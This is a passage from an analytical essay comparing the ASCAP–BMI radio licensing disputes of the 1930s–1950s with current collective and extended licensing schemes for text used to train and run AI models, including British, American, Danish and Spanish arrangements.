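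Before 1932, radio stations had been playing these composers' songs without paying for them. This is a problem for NAB's claim that outsiders went unheard because stations would not pay twice. A station that expected no bill from an outsider could play the song for free, so songwriters left out of ASCAP sometimes lost royalties but not airtime. Country music was also on the air. NBC carried the "National Barn Dance" from 1933 and the "Grand Ole Opry" from 1939, and many southern stations had live country performers in the early morning or at noon. But these styles had no regular place in the main evening programmes, which came from New York, Chicago and Hollywood and aimed at a broad middle-class audience. The networks might well have chosen the same music under any licensing system.

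### Ten months without ASCAP

Stations' payments to ASCAP rose from $960,000 in 1931 to $4.3 million in 1939. Since 1932 ASCAP had charged a percentage of a station's advertising revenue, including revenue from news and other programmes without music. The contract was due to expire at the end of 1940. Broadcasters tried to open talks in the summer of 1939, but when their delegation arrived for a meeting on August 2, it learned that ASCAP's president was on holiday in California.

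In September 1939 the broadcasters voted to create their own source of music. Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI) received its charter that October and opened in February 1940. Some 600 broadcasting organisations pledged half as much as they had paid ASCAP in 1937. A month later ASCAP announced terms that would cost broadcasters about $9 million a year, roughly double what they had been paying, and they refused.

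Radio stations' licences to play ASCAP music ran out at midnight on December 31, 1940. About 200 small stations had signed with ASCAP separately, but NBC and CBS could not legally play any of its music. ASCAP controlled more than a million songs, according to the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper. BMI had about 36,000, from 52 publishers.

To fill the gap, BMI hired a staff of 87 to arrange music that was out of copyright. Stephen Foster, who had died in 1864, became one of the most-played composers in the country, especially for "Jeannie With the Light Brown Hair". Glenn Miller recorded a swing version of "Song of the Volga Boatmen". BMI also got Latin, blues and country songs from the publisher Ralph Peer, more country songs from two smaller firms, and the old catalogue of E. B. Marks, one of the few established publishers to leave ASCAP. The Society of Jewish Composers added 2,500 songs.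 By early 1941, BMI's own publishing arm was turning out fourteen new popular songs a week.

Time's *Radio No Letup* reported in January that many radio showmen were annoyed with the new repertoire. Within a month, the dispute over fees had also changed what people danced to. The article reported that Arthur Murray had introduced BMI tunes in his dancing schools because he thought pupils who practised to the radio at home would have to know them.

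The Mutual network settled with ASCAP in May 1941, and NBC and CBS resumed playing ASCAP songs at the end of October. Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music* puts the new rates at 2.75% of net time sales on network broadcasts and 2.25% on local programmes. The rate under the old contract had reached 5% of advertising sales, so broadcasters had cut it by about half.

These ten months are the clearest evidence in this history that a licence can determine what the public hears. The licence changed overnight on New Year's Eve while listeners' tastes, the songs, the singers and the stations stayed the same, and the networks went from playing mostly ASCAP music to playing none. But much of what replaced it was Stephen Foster songs, folk tunes and new pop songs in the familiar style. When the networks lost the mainstream songs, they first looked for the closest substitute they could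 use. This helped excluded songwriters somewhat, though that was not its purpose. ASCAP's songs returned to the air once the networks had a licence to play them again.

### What the antitrust decrees required

The Justice Department was pursuing ASCAP at the same time. iHeartMedia (2019), a radio company that wants to keep the resulting restrictions, summarises the government's complaint of February 1941. The complaint alleged that ASCAP's board had excluded many composers to protect existing members, and that the society demanded exclusive rights from those it admitted so that stations could not buy songs directly from them. It also alleged that ASCAP would not give stations a complete list of its songs, which left them unable to tell whether they were playing ASCAP music. A station in that position would be wise to buy the blanket licence to be safe.

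ASCAP and BMI both settled in 1941 by accepting consent decrees, court orders that both parties to a case agree on. ASCAP's decree cut the admission requirement from five published songs to one and gave members a vote for the board. A 1950 revision ordered ASCAP to admit any writer with one published song and any publisher that had been in business on a commercial scale for a year.

The 1941 decree made ASCAP offer broadcasters a per-programme licence as an alternative to the blanket licence, so a station could pay only for programmes that used the society's music. The 1950 revision stated explicitly that ASCAP could hold only non-exclusive rights, so members remained free to license their songs directly. It also let a federal court in New York set a reasonable fee when ASCAP and a user could not agree. BMI became subject to the same kind of "rate court" in 1994. Both societies must now grant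 a licence to anyone who asks, and the fee can be settled later. The Television Music License Committee values this rule because it stops a society from threatening an infringement suit to force up the price. The Justice Department reviewed the decrees between 2014 and 2016 and left them unchanged.

The decrees make it harder to say what BMI achieved. Between 1939 and 1956, ASCAP grew from about 1,100 writers to 3,732 active and 451 non-participating ones, and from 137 publishers to 974. Broadcasting Telecasting's *ASCAP's War on BMI* (1957) reports BMI's view that it caused much of this growth, because competition had forced ASCAP to open its closed membership. But barely a year after BMI opened, a court ordered ASCAP to lower its entry requirement. Either the competition or the court order could have produced the growth, and membership totals alone can't separate their effects.

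### How much BMI changed what listeners heard

BMI had an "open door" for writers and publishers of any kind of music. It paid advances to new publishers and monitored local stations and recorded music, which ASCAP did not do until 1950. A song that was popular only on southern stations could therefore earn money from BMI but not from ASCAP. Kingsbury and colleagues credit these policies with an explosion of American music. Rosen, who was not writing for an anniversary, goes further in one respect, writing that BMI music "came to dominate the radio airwaves" after rock and roll arrived.

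The figures from the 1950s do not support Rosen on this point.

| What the figure measures | Period | ASCAP's share | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular music licensed in the United States | 1930s | 85–90% | An estimate repeated by the Sun Journal |
| Radio performances of copyrighted works | 1955 | 84.05% | ASCAP's records |
| Television performances of copyrighted works | 1955 | 89.64% | ASCAP's records |
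| Music played on local radio stations | 1960 | Nearly two-thirds | BMI's chairman |

ASCAP gave the two 1955 figures to a House antitrust subcommittee. They count performances rather than songs, so a standard played a thousand times counts a thousand times, and they exclude music in the public domain. Broadcasting Telecasting warned that they probably reflected mostly network programmes, and that BMI did better on independent stations. The 1930s estimate of 85–90% seems to concern the music that ASCAP licensed rather than how often stations played it, so comparing it with the 84% for 1955 would not show that BMI had changed almost nothing.

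Sydney Kaye, BMI's chairman, said that BMI supplied only a third of the music on local stations and ASCAP practically all the rest (Broadcasting Telecasting, 1960). He was defending BMI against the charge that broadcasters had conspired to push its songs, so he had a motive to make BMI's share look small. But if his figure and ASCAP's are both roughly right, ASCAP's share of all radio play in the late 1950s was between two-thirds and 84%, whatever the mix of network and local stations.

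Rosen's narrower claim, that nearly all the famous early rock and roll hits came from BMI publishers, is better supported. BMI could have most of the new hits and still supply a minority of the music on the air, because new hits are a small part of what stations play and ASCAP still had decades of standards by Irving Berlin, Cole Porter and others. Kaye himself noted that BMI's share was higher in surveys that included sales of records and sheet music than in surveys of disc jockeys' choices alone.

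BMI's open admission policy did not guarantee publishers airplay. According to BMI's own files, it had contracts with some 2,590 publishers in 1956, and 2,230 of them, or 86%, had no songs performed on network radio in the second quarter of that year. Many were one-man firms, and some may have done well on local stations. Admission gave publishers a licence and a way to get paid, but others still decided whether to play their songs.

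#### Whether stations had a reason to favour BMI

Thirty-three ASCAP songwriters sued for $150 million in 1953, arguing that broadcasters unfairly favoured BMI's music because they owned BMI. Broadcasting Telecasting, whose readers were the broadcasters being accused, replied that virtually every station now had a blanket licence from both societies. A station with both licences paid the same fees whichever songs it chose. BMI even had less money left over when stations played more of its music, because it paid its writers and publishers for each performance.

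Once a station had blanket licences from both ASCAP and BMI, playing one more song from either catalogue cost it nothing extra, and the advantage that NAB had complained of in 1940 disappeared. The station could try a country song from BMI's catalogue without paying more or searching for the owner. This was probably the most important thing BMI did for its songwriters.

The songwriters' case had a little more substance than the magazine suggested. Oscar Hammerstein, who was helping to pay for the suit, testified that he knew of no station that discriminated, but one lyricist's testimony is weak evidence about 4,000 stations. Broadcasters also had a long-term interest in BMI's success, since a stronger BMI would improve their bargaining position when ASCAP's licence next came up for renewal. However, BMI reported that its heaviest users were independent stations that owned none of its stock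 and so would have had less reason to join a conspiracy.

Stations with per-programme licences provide better evidence of the effect of price. Suppose such a licence costs 8% of the revenue of any programme that uses ASCAP music. In a programme that earns $100, the first ASCAP song costs the station $8 and the rest are free. The station saves money only by leaving ASCAP music out of the whole programme. According to Broadcasting Telecasting, ASCAP had collected evidence that some stations did this in the early days, playing only non-ASCAP music in certain programmes on certain days. The practice no longer saved those stations money once they moved to blanket licences.

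#### Small labels, new stations and television

BMI opened in 1940, but rock and roll became popular only in the mid-1950s. In the late 1940s, pop still made up more than two-thirds of record sales, and BMI concentrated on it. If admission to a licensing society had been the main obstacle, rock and roll would probably have become popular sooner.

"Why 1955?", a 1990 article by the sociologist Richard Peterson, tried to explain the timing of rock music's rise and counted the rivalry between ASCAP and BMI as one cause among several. After the war, regulators licensed many new radio stations. Television then took the national advertisers and big variety shows from network radio, so stations needed cheap local programmes, and the cheapest were disc jockeys playing records. Small record companies, helped by new discs that were light and durable enough to post, supplied the music that the large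 companies had neglected.

Garofalo's account fits Peterson's. He describes hundreds of locally programmed stations bringing rhythm and blues to a national audience by playing records from independent labels such as Atlantic in New York, Chess in Chicago and King in Cincinnati. The signal of one Memphis station, WDIA, could reach nearly a tenth of the country's Black population. WDIA could support itself by serving listeners the networks ignored, whereas a network programmer in New York had to please the whole country.

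These explanations are compatible with BMI having played a part. Many of the independent labels set up BMI publishing houses, because BMI paid for recorded music and would advance them cash. The new stations needed a licence to play the labels' music, and the BMI licence already covered it. But BMI may not have been indispensable, because by 1950 ASCAP had to admit anyone with one published song. Without BMI, some rhythm and blues writers would have joined ASCAP, others would have had their songs broadcast without payment, as the Yiddish composers had, and some might have given up. We can't know how many would have been in each group. From the record, I think BMI made the new music easier to finance and to play, while television and the new stations created most of the demand for it.

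### From songs to text

Blanket licences create much the same incentives for text as for music. Once a developer has paid a collecting society for its whole repertoire, using another of the society's works costs almost nothing, whereas using an outsider's work requires a separate negotiation. If writers need a publisher or a certain number of published works to join, the developer will have a reason to overlook those who don't qualify. A second society with easier entry could remove that reason, as BMI did for radio. The developer would still decide how much of a new member's writing a model learns from by setting the filter and the sampling weights, much as radio programmers and disc jockeys chose the songs.

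Stations played the Yiddish composers' songs without paying, much as developers have trained language models on unlicensed text. Where work is used this way, exclusion from a licensing society affects a writer's income more than it affects what the corpus contains.

The comparison is weakest on the question of what a missing licence removes. A station that wants to play "Stardust" needs permission for "Stardust", and no other song will do. A model can learn the result of an election from any newspaper that printed it. Suppose a developer has licensed a tenth of all sources, chosen at random. If only one source carries a fact, there is a 10% chance that the fact is in the corpus. With *n* sources, the chance is

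$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^n$$

which comes to 65% for ten sources and 96% for thirty.

Licences aren't random, though. If a developer has licensed the national papers but no village ones, a council decision reported only in village papers will be missing from the training data, however many of them covered it. Turns of phrase, local jokes and ways of arguing are also harder to replace than facts, since another writer may report the same event differently. For these, losing a group of writers is more like losing ASCAP's catalogue in 1941, when the networks couldn't play Cole Porter's songs even though they still had plenty of other music.

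Licensing changes also take effect more slowly in a language model than they did on radio. ASCAP's songs left the networks at midnight and returned ten months later, and anyone with a radio could hear both changes. Starting or ending a licence has no effect on a model until the developer trains again. Even then, outsiders would find it hard to notice that a newspaper had entered or left the corpus. ASCAP and BMI could count performances by listening to the radio or reading stations' programme logs, but a chatbot's answers contain no comparable record of whose writing it learned from.

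## Voluntary collective licences and who joins them

The societies that now offer AI licences for text have open admission policies, closer to BMI's than to the old ASCAP's. Britain's scheme accepts publishers of any size, and the largest American collective charges nothing to join. But joining is voluntary, so publishers that never reply to the invitation are left out, like the songwriters ASCAP rejected.

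### From mandate to delivery

A society can license only what its members have authorised. This authorisation, called a mandate, covers particular works and uses, and a mandate written for photocopying may not cover training a model. A society with thousands of members may therefore start its AI licence with hardly any works in it. In *Collective Management*, an essay on the Copyright Clearance Center's website, Gervais and Finlay (2026) argue for these licences and expect societies to need clearer mandates for AI.

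In Britain, three bodies share the work. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells the licences, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) represents publishers, and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) represents authors. Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*, a law firm's note, and Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, describe how a text gets from a publisher to a developer:

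1. The publisher opts in through PLS, whether or not it is already a member.
2. It chooses which works to offer and for which uses. The options are training, retrieval and fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts an existing model to a narrower job.
3. It finds the files and supplies them to an online store that the CLA has built.
4. A developer pays a fee and takes text from the store under set guidelines.
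5. The money goes back to the publishers, after the societies' costs.

Publishers decide on each use separately, so the number who join a licence can overstate how much a developer may train on. If 1,000 publishers joined and 700 of them allowed only retrieval, the developer could train only on works from the other 300.

The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), an American society founded in 1978, sells permission to use texts but does not supply them. Its *AI Systems Training License* (2026) covers content that the customer already buys or subscribes to, so in practice developers can use only that part of CCC's repertoire. A poetry magazine could join and still never reach a training corpus, because no developer subscribes to it.

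The RSL Collective, which renamed itself the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) in November 2026, relies on crawlers to collect pages from publishers' websites. RSL stands for Really Simple Licensing, a standard for stating licence terms in a file that crawlers can read. A publisher puts the file on its website and can also use it to join the collective. RSL's co-founder Doug Leeds told the Reuters Institute that publishers can withdraw particular articles at any moment or refuse a particular developer. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which carry traffic for many websites, have agreed to check crawlers against the standard. Without such checks, a crawler could ignore an RSL file as easily as robots.txt.

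### What is on offer, and who has bought it

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) is late with its licence for training generative AI. *CLA announces development of Generative AI Training Licence* gave the third quarter of 2025 as the date, but *CLA's response to UK copyright and AI consultation findings* gave 2026. At the London Book Fair in March 2026, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) invited publishers to opt in, while the CLA was still in early discussions with AI companies.

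More than 250 UK publishers have opted in to the collective AI licensing scheme, according to Books+Publishing's *More than 250 UK publishers opt in to collective AI licensing scheme*. Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) represents over 4,500 publishers (ALPSP, *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence*, 2025). If all 250 were PLS members, they would make up less than 6% of its members. They could still hold much more than 6% of the text, since one academic press may publish more than hundreds of small firms combined.

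The Copyright Licensing Agency's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* invites developers to apply but names no customers. Publishers' Licensing Services' *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) describes collective licensing as a "possible route", although the scheme had by then been open to publishers for half a year.

CCC's newer licence is for companies whose AI systems, such as customer chatbots, will serve people outside the company. Its older annual licence allowed some AI uses, but only inside the licensee's organisation. In a 2025 conference document, WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, described the newer licence as recently announced. In its account of the licence, CCC doesn't name any licensees or say how many works are covered.

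RSL launched its standard and its collective on September 10, 2025, according to the RSL Collective. Reported membership grew from over 50 partners in Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL's AI content* to about 1,500 media members in the Reuters Institute's account and more than 3,000 in November 2026. These figures may not count the same thing. The RSL Collective's *Written evidence (AIC0023)* to the British Parliament uses 1,500 for the publishers, brands, technology companies and standards bodies that had adopted the standard. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the latest figure from the launch announcement, where it covers media brands, content owners and platforms. A newspaper group with 40 titles might also count as either one member or 40.

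The ILC has a customer. On November 12, 2026, it announced that Yahoo would pay a blanket fee to use members' work in Scout, its AI search engine. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, reports that the fee depends on revenue, though Leeds would not disclose the amount. (How the collective divides it among publishers is a separate matter.)

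Yahoo, the first buyer, had joined the ILC as a publisher when it opened in 2025, so it was also a seller. BMI began similarly, with broadcasters as both its owners and its customers. The Yahoo deal is good evidence that the ILC can administer a licence, but weaker evidence that a developer with no stake in publishing would buy one. The licence covers retrieval for AI answers, and nothing in the announcement provides for training on members' text.

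Sweden's music society, STIM, launched a licence for training music generators in September 2025, with the Stockholm start-up Songfox as its first licensee. Licensees must use software that traces generated music back to the songs behind it, and they pay STIM a share of their revenue. The licence doesn't supply prose to language models, but it shows that a society can sell a training licence, at least to a small company.

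| Scheme | Launch | Works | Permitted uses | Known licensees | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLA generative AI training licence | Opened to publishers in March 2026 | Books, magazines, journals, digital news | Training, fine-tuning, retrieval, as each publisher chooses | None named | Over 250 publishers |
| CCC AI Systems Training License | Announced by 2025 | Content the licensee already buys | Training systems for outside users, and running them | None named | None given |
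| ILC, formerly RSL Collective | September 2025; first licensee November 2026 | Websites, including news and forums | AI answers, in Yahoo's case | Yahoo | Over 3,000 brands, owners and platforms |
| STIM AI licence | September 2025 | Music | Training music generators | Songfox | A society of over 100,000 members |

A survey of member states by the Council of the European Union found that collective licences for AI remain rare, which is consistent with the schemes' short list of customers. The licences are on offer, but they have so far had little effect on which texts are in training corpora.

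### Denmark, where nearly every publisher joined

Low membership can't explain why developers haven't bought a licence in Denmark. Danish publishers set up the Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO) in 2021, and it represents almost the whole of the country's news industry. According to the Reuters Institute, it is the only such society in Europe to include both private news companies and the public broadcaster. (Danish law also allows some licences to extend to non-members.)

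DPCMO first negotiated with search engines, social networks and news apps. After ChatGPT appeared, its members widened its mandate to cover generative AI and text mining. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant for the article snippets in search results. The agreements are interim because DPCMO and Google disagree about what the journalism is worth.

DPCMO has had less success with AI developers. It signed with ProRata to create a Danish chatbot that draws only on licensed text. It has no deal with OpenAI, and because its members have kept negotiating as a group, no individual Danish publisher has one either. DPCMO offered mediation or arbitration to companies including OpenAI, Meta and TikTok, but these procedures are voluntary and many declined.

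In February 2026 DPCMO announced lawsuits against OpenAI and LinkedIn. It alleges that OpenAI trained on Danish journalism until at least the summer of 2024 and gave publishers no way to opt out until at least the summer of 2023. DPCMO was the first united group of publishers in Europe to sue OpenAI. Karen Rønde, DPCMO's chief executive, told the Reuters Institute that it would rather have signed commercial deals. She described the collective approach as a way to defend cultural and linguistic diversity as well as to get paid.

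Collective bargaining changes how much text a developer can license and from whom. Suppose the largest Danish publisher holds a third of the country's news text and would sign alone, as its counterparts elsewhere did. The developer would then license a third of the text, all from one company. If all the publishers bargain together, the developer gets either nearly all the text or none, so the collective approach yields more text on average only if the chance of a deal is better than one in three. When it succeeds, though, local papers in Jutland are licensed at the same time as the Copenhagen dailies.

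So far the refusal has probably cost Danish publishers money without keeping much of their older text out of OpenAI's training data, since by Rønde's account OpenAI doesn't dispute having trained on it. In 1941 the American networks stopped playing ASCAP's songs because they expected courts to punish them if they kept playing them. DPCMO can't put the same pressure on OpenAI unless it wins in court or its members can block crawlers effectively. Its members now have easy access to blocking tools from Cloudflare and TollBit, which charges AI crawlers for access. Even if DPCMO wins in court, OpenAI could decide that a licence isn't worth the price for a language with about six million speakers, and leave Danish news out of later models.

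### SPUR sets standards but sells nothing

Some of the publishers with the most bargaining power have chosen a looser kind of cooperation. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph founded the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. Mediahuis, AP and the French company CMA Media later joined as founding members. More than 40 others joined in October, including The New York Times, The Atlantic and The Economist (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

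SPUR is working on technical standards and a common licensing framework, but it doesn't negotiate for its members or set prices. The New York Times still has its contract with Amazon and its lawsuit against OpenAI. David Buttle, a project lead at SPUR speaking in a personal capacity, told the Reuters Institute that publishers are too fragmented to influence standards against a handful of very rich technology companies.

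A developer that wants the work of SPUR's members still needs a contract with each of them. If each negotiation cost $50,000, an invented figure, 48 contracts would cost $2.4 million before any payment for text. If a shared standard cut that to $10,000 each, the total would fall to $480,000. Smaller publishers outside SPUR could also benefit if developers accepted the same standard terms from them, though each developer would still choose which publishers to sign.

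### Who stays out of the repertoire

Rightsholders choose whether to join a voluntary collective licence, and those who join are unlikely to be a random sample. Two quantities determine a group's coverage: the share of its words whose owners have heard of the scheme (h), and the share of those words that the owners then include (j).

$$c_g = h_g \times j_g$$

In the earlier invented example, large publishers held 30 billion words and small ones held 70 billion. Suppose every large publisher hears of a new collective licence, but those holding 60% of the large publishers' words prefer their own deals. The small publishers that hear of it hold only a quarter of the small publishers' words, but they put 80% of those words into the licence. It then covers 40% of the large publishers' words and 20% of the small publishers' words, so its repertoire holds 12 billion words from large publishers and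 14 billion from small ones. Small publishers make up 54% of the repertoire, compared with 70% of all the text, even though those that heard of the licence were twice as willing to join.

If a developer also signs the large publishers that stayed out, it adds 18 billion words from large publishers, and the small publishers' share falls to 32%. That is still higher than the 23% they had under bilateral licences alone in the earlier example. These invented figures illustrate how a collective licence can help small publishers and still leave them under-represented. The real values of h and j are hard to estimate because the societies report numbers of publishers rather than words.

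Serena Dederding, the CLA's general counsel, told the UK Parliament that a wide group of creators couldn't yet reach the licensing market. The CLA designed its licence for them, but the licence covers only works that rightsholders have registered, according to National Law Review. A press with two employees has to learn that the scheme exists, check which digital rights its authors granted, and find the files before it knows whether any developer will pay.

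The Copyright Licensing Agency's *AI Solution* directs publishers to Publishers' Licensing Services and authors to the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society. The 2026 launch concentrated on publishers, who were to choose and supply the works. A self-published novelist has no publisher to do this for her, and she may not think of herself as a rightsholder who needs a collecting society.

**Foreign and minority-language writers.** Most societies are national, so whether a writer can join an AI licence depends partly on whether one exists in their country. Leeds wants the collective to exchange repertoires with national societies, as music societies do, so that a foreign developer could license Danish articles through one contract. This would help only where a national society exists and has a mandate for AI. Developers may well want such text. PLS reports that speakers at its industry's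 autumn conference listed multilingual and local-language material among five areas of strong demand, alongside news, academic journals, medical literature and reference works. PLS has an interest in telling publishers that buyers are waiting, but the list at least suggests that part of the problem is a lack of organised sellers.

**Forum and blog authors.** People who post on Reddit, Medium or Quora are in the ILC's repertoire because the platform joined for them. Independent bloggers can post an RSL file for free, but they have to know about it and be able to edit their site. RSL grew out of RSS, an older format that lets other programs follow a site's updates. The RSL Collective says more than 30 million sites use RSS. Three thousand members would be one for every 10,000 of those sites, though this comparison is rough because a platform such as Reddit counts as one member but has millions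 of writers.

**Large publishers with their own deals** have less reason to join, although the ILC has attracted quite a few, including the Guardian, AP and USA Today. It charges nothing and leaves them free to sell elsewhere. Veseling (2026) reports in *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* that John Boyden, RSL's head of partnerships, said a publisher can join one month and leave the next. Members can also decline individual licences, so a licensee won't necessarily get articles from every publisher on the membership list.

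### Objections and the societies' replies

One legal objection is that societies may charge for uses that need no licence. *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) examines whether Nordic societies break EU rules on collective management when their licences extend to uses that copyright exceptions already allow. According to Still, it is clear that such uses need no permission and that including protected works in an AI's output does. How far the exceptions cover training is less certain. If Article 4 does cover it, a publisher that joins a society but never reserves its rights is offering a paid licence for a use the law already allows without one.

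Gervais and Finlay reply that the limits of exceptions are often unclear and that a licence removes that doubt. The CLA adds an indemnity, a promise to protect the licensee against other people's infringement claims. A cautious bank might pay for this, but a developer that has already trained on the open web and expects to win in court has less reason to, at least for text it can already access.

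#### Bargaining power

The Danish case is the best evidence that a collecting society can represent nearly everyone and still fail to get a deal. Tom West, the chief executive of PLS, gave Tobitt three reasons to expect large developers to pay anyway: publishers are closing their sites to crawlers, lawsuits make unlicensed text risky to use, and developers are realising that they need people to keep writing. The first reason depends on the blocks working, and the second depends on courts ruling for publishers. The third is a weak reason for any single developer to pay, because that developer would benefit from healthy publishers even if only its rivals paid.

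Publishers still have high hopes for the market. Mather Economics, a firm that analyses publishing businesses, estimated in November 2026 that collective licensing could bring publishers 15–35% of AI companies' revenue. Its calculation used the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which held an ILC licence. In April 2026, Boyden had said that the vast majority of publishers earned "effectively zero" from AI.

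#### Pooled prices

A single price for many publishers' work can drive away those whose work is worth most. Suppose three publishers could sell their text directly for $90,000, $60,000 and $30,000 a year. They pool it, sell the bundle for $180,000 and split the money equally, so each gets $60,000. The first publisher can earn more alone, so it leaves. The remaining two get $45,000 each, so the second leaves as well, and only the publisher whose text is worth least remains.

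Negotiation costs can stop this. If a direct deal costs $50,000 to negotiate, the first publisher would keep only $40,000 of its $90,000 in the first year, so it has a reason to stay. A publisher that could earn $1 million would still leave. Gervais and Finlay accept that direct deals suit large and valuable catalogues, and see collective licences as a complement for everyone else. Societies can also pay more to members whose work gets more use, which gives those members less reason to leave, but this is easier for retrieval than for training.

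#### An incomplete repertoire

Radio stations bought ASCAP's blanket licence because it covered most of the popular songs they wanted to play. The CLA's licence covers only the publishers that opted in, so any other publisher can still sue a licensed developer that trains on its crawled pages. British publishers are also split between societies, because some magazines license through NLA Media Access, which is considering a separate AI scheme.

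A developer could avoid that risk by training only on what it licensed, but it would have very little text. If each of 250 publishers supplied 50 books of 100,000 words, the store would hold 1.25 billion words, or one eight-thousandth of a ten-trillion-word corpus. West says the store's value lies in niche material that developers would struggle to collect from many separate owners. That argument makes more sense for fine-tuning and retrieval than for building a general model. The CLA expects customers for fine-tuning to include organisations in healthcare, law, finance and education, which can adapt an existing model with far less text than its developer needed to train it.

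## Licences that cover people who never signed

A developer that buys the CLA's licence can still face claims from any publisher the licence doesn't cover. A legislature can address this by extending the licence to people who never joined or by granting the permission itself. It can also charge developers without deciding what they may copy. The table shows each arrangement in its simplest form, though most real proposals combine them.

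| | Extended collective licence | Statutory licence | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A society and a user sign a contract | Someone makes a use that the law permits | A company sells a product that the law names |
| Whose work it covers | Members' works and similar works by non-members | Every work of the kinds the law names | None |
| Who may leave | Any non-member | Nobody | Nobody needs to, since it takes away no rights |
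| Who pays | The user that signed | Every user that relies on it | The seller |
| What the developer receives | Permission for the whole field, except for works whose owners opt out | Permission for the whole field | Nothing, unless the law adds protection from lawsuits |

An extended or statutory licence can raise a group's coverage, but none of these arrangements obliges a developer to train on anything.

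### From Nordic radio to Article 12

Around 1960, public broadcasters in the Nordic countries had the same gap in their music licences. They had contracts with the national societies but played too much music to check whether each composer was a member. *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (Axhamn, 2025) recounts that they began to broadcast without checking. The societies promised to cover any claims from non-members, but playing a non-member's song was still an infringement, and the broadcasters risked criminal penalties.

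The broadcasters first asked for a compulsory, or statutory, licence. Rightsholders' organisations and the committee drafting the law rejected this as too great an intrusion on authors' rights. They preferred a second proposal, the extended collective licence, which kept free negotiation and let outsiders claim payment or opt out.

In the 1980s legislators applied the idea to photocopying in schools, where nobody could track which pages teachers copied. Schools paid a lump sum based on rough statistics from a few institutions. The law therefore required the society to treat outsiders like members when it shared out the money. It also let outsiders claim individual payment if they could prove how much a school had copied. The right to claim individually would be of little use to a writer whose text is in a training corpus, because developers rarely reveal what they trained on.

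In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in *Soulier and Doke*, that a somewhat similar French scheme limited authors' rights. The ruling put the Nordic licences in doubt, and Sweden and other member states responded by proposing what became Article 12 of the 2019 copyright directive. Member states don't have to allow extended licences, but those that do must meet these conditions, as Axhamn sets them out:

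1. The licence applies only to a well-defined area of use, where asking each rightsholder is typically so burdensome that no licence would result.
2. The society's mandates make it sufficiently representative of the rightsholders in that type of work, and of the rights it licenses, in that country.
3. Non-members get equal treatment.
4. Non-members can exclude their works.
5. Rightsholders can find out about the licence, and about how to leave it, from a reasonable time before anyone uses their works. Nobody has to notify them individually, and a notice on the society's website is generally enough under Swedish law.

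Training a language model fits the first condition well. The second is less strict than it sounds, because a society can count as representative without having members from every group. Sweden requires a society to represent a majority of the authors whose works are used in the relevant area. Suppose 900 authors in an area write in the majority language and 100 in a minority language. A society with 600 members, all of whom write in the majority language, meets the requirement and can license the work of all 1,000 authors. The minority-language authors can claim payment, but they have no part in setting the terms.

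### Denmark's two opt-outs

On December 8, 2025, the Danish Ministry of Culture approved the country's first extended licence for text mining and AI. Foged (2026), in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*, describes the licence's scope as narrow. The society Tekst & Node may license literary works for internal use in AI tools. Permitted uses include teaching in primary schools, administration in educational institutions, and companies' own AI tools. OpenAI couldn't use this licence to train a model for the public, so the approval has little bearing on the text used to train the main chatbots.

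Any extended licence for AI training in the EU would have to fit around Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive, which lets developers mine text unless the owner has opted out. Member states can't override that exception. Wolters Kluwer concludes that a national licence for mining can operate only where the owner has validly opted out of Article 4. An owner who wants to keep a work out altogether must then opt out of the licence as well.

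| What the publisher does | May a developer mine its text? | Is the publisher owed money? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, under Article 4 | No |
| Reserves its text once | Yes, if the developer buys the extended licence | Yes |
| Reserves its text and leaves the licence | Only under a direct contract | Only under that contract |

The Nordic countries devised extended licences to cover authors who never join a collecting society. In the first row of the table, those authors are paid nothing because their text can already be used for free by law. This does not apply to many large Danish organisations. The public broadcaster DR and the newspaper group JP/Politikens Hus have reserved their rights, and the publishers' association Danske Forlag has advised its members to do the same.

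The earlier opt-out example shows how this could work for training. Large publishers reserved 60% of their 30 billion words and small publishers reserved 10% of their 70 billion, which left developers 12 billion and 63 billion. Suppose a society offers an extended licence for the reserved text. The large publishers withdraw half of theirs to sell directly, and the small ones withdraw nothing. A developer that buys the licence gains 9 billion words from large publishers and 7 billion from small ones. The small publishers' share of the usable text falls from 84% to 77%, closer to their 70% share of everything published. But the fee covers only the 16 billion reserved words, so the small publishers earn nothing from their other 63 billion.

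This assumes that Article 4 covers training, as Szpunar advised the Court of Justice. If the Court disagrees, the first row of the table no longer applies to training, and silent publishers would also receive payment under an extended licence. Foged assumes that Tekst & Node's licence already covers some uses that go beyond the exception. For those uses, a Danish publisher that does nothing is entitled to a share of the fee.

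### Spain's draft decree and the difficulty of leaving

Spain was the first EU country to attempt an extended licence designed for generative AI. The government published a draft royal decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after strong opposition from authors' organisations. Collecting societies, by contrast, favoured extended licences in their answers to an EU Council questionnaire, according to Wolters Kluwer. The two groups have different interests because an extended licence lets a society license works by people who never joined it, while authors have to act if they want to keep control.

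Under the Spanish draft, a developer would have had ten working days to "cease using" a work after its owner opted out. The decree didn't explain what this meant for a model already on the market. The only sure way to remove a work's influence from a trained model is to retrain the model without that work. If every opt-out required retraining, no developer would buy the licence. If an opt-out affects only future models, an author who hears about the licence a month after training has no way to withdraw from the current model.

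Photocopying licences don't have this problem, because a school that loses permission to copy a poem can stop copying it the next day. Opting out of training is most useful before the training begins. Article 12's requirement of publicity "a reasonable time" beforehand therefore matters much more for training than it did for schools. A notice on a society's website seems a poor way to meet it, because a village newspaper that has never heard of the society won't see the notice.

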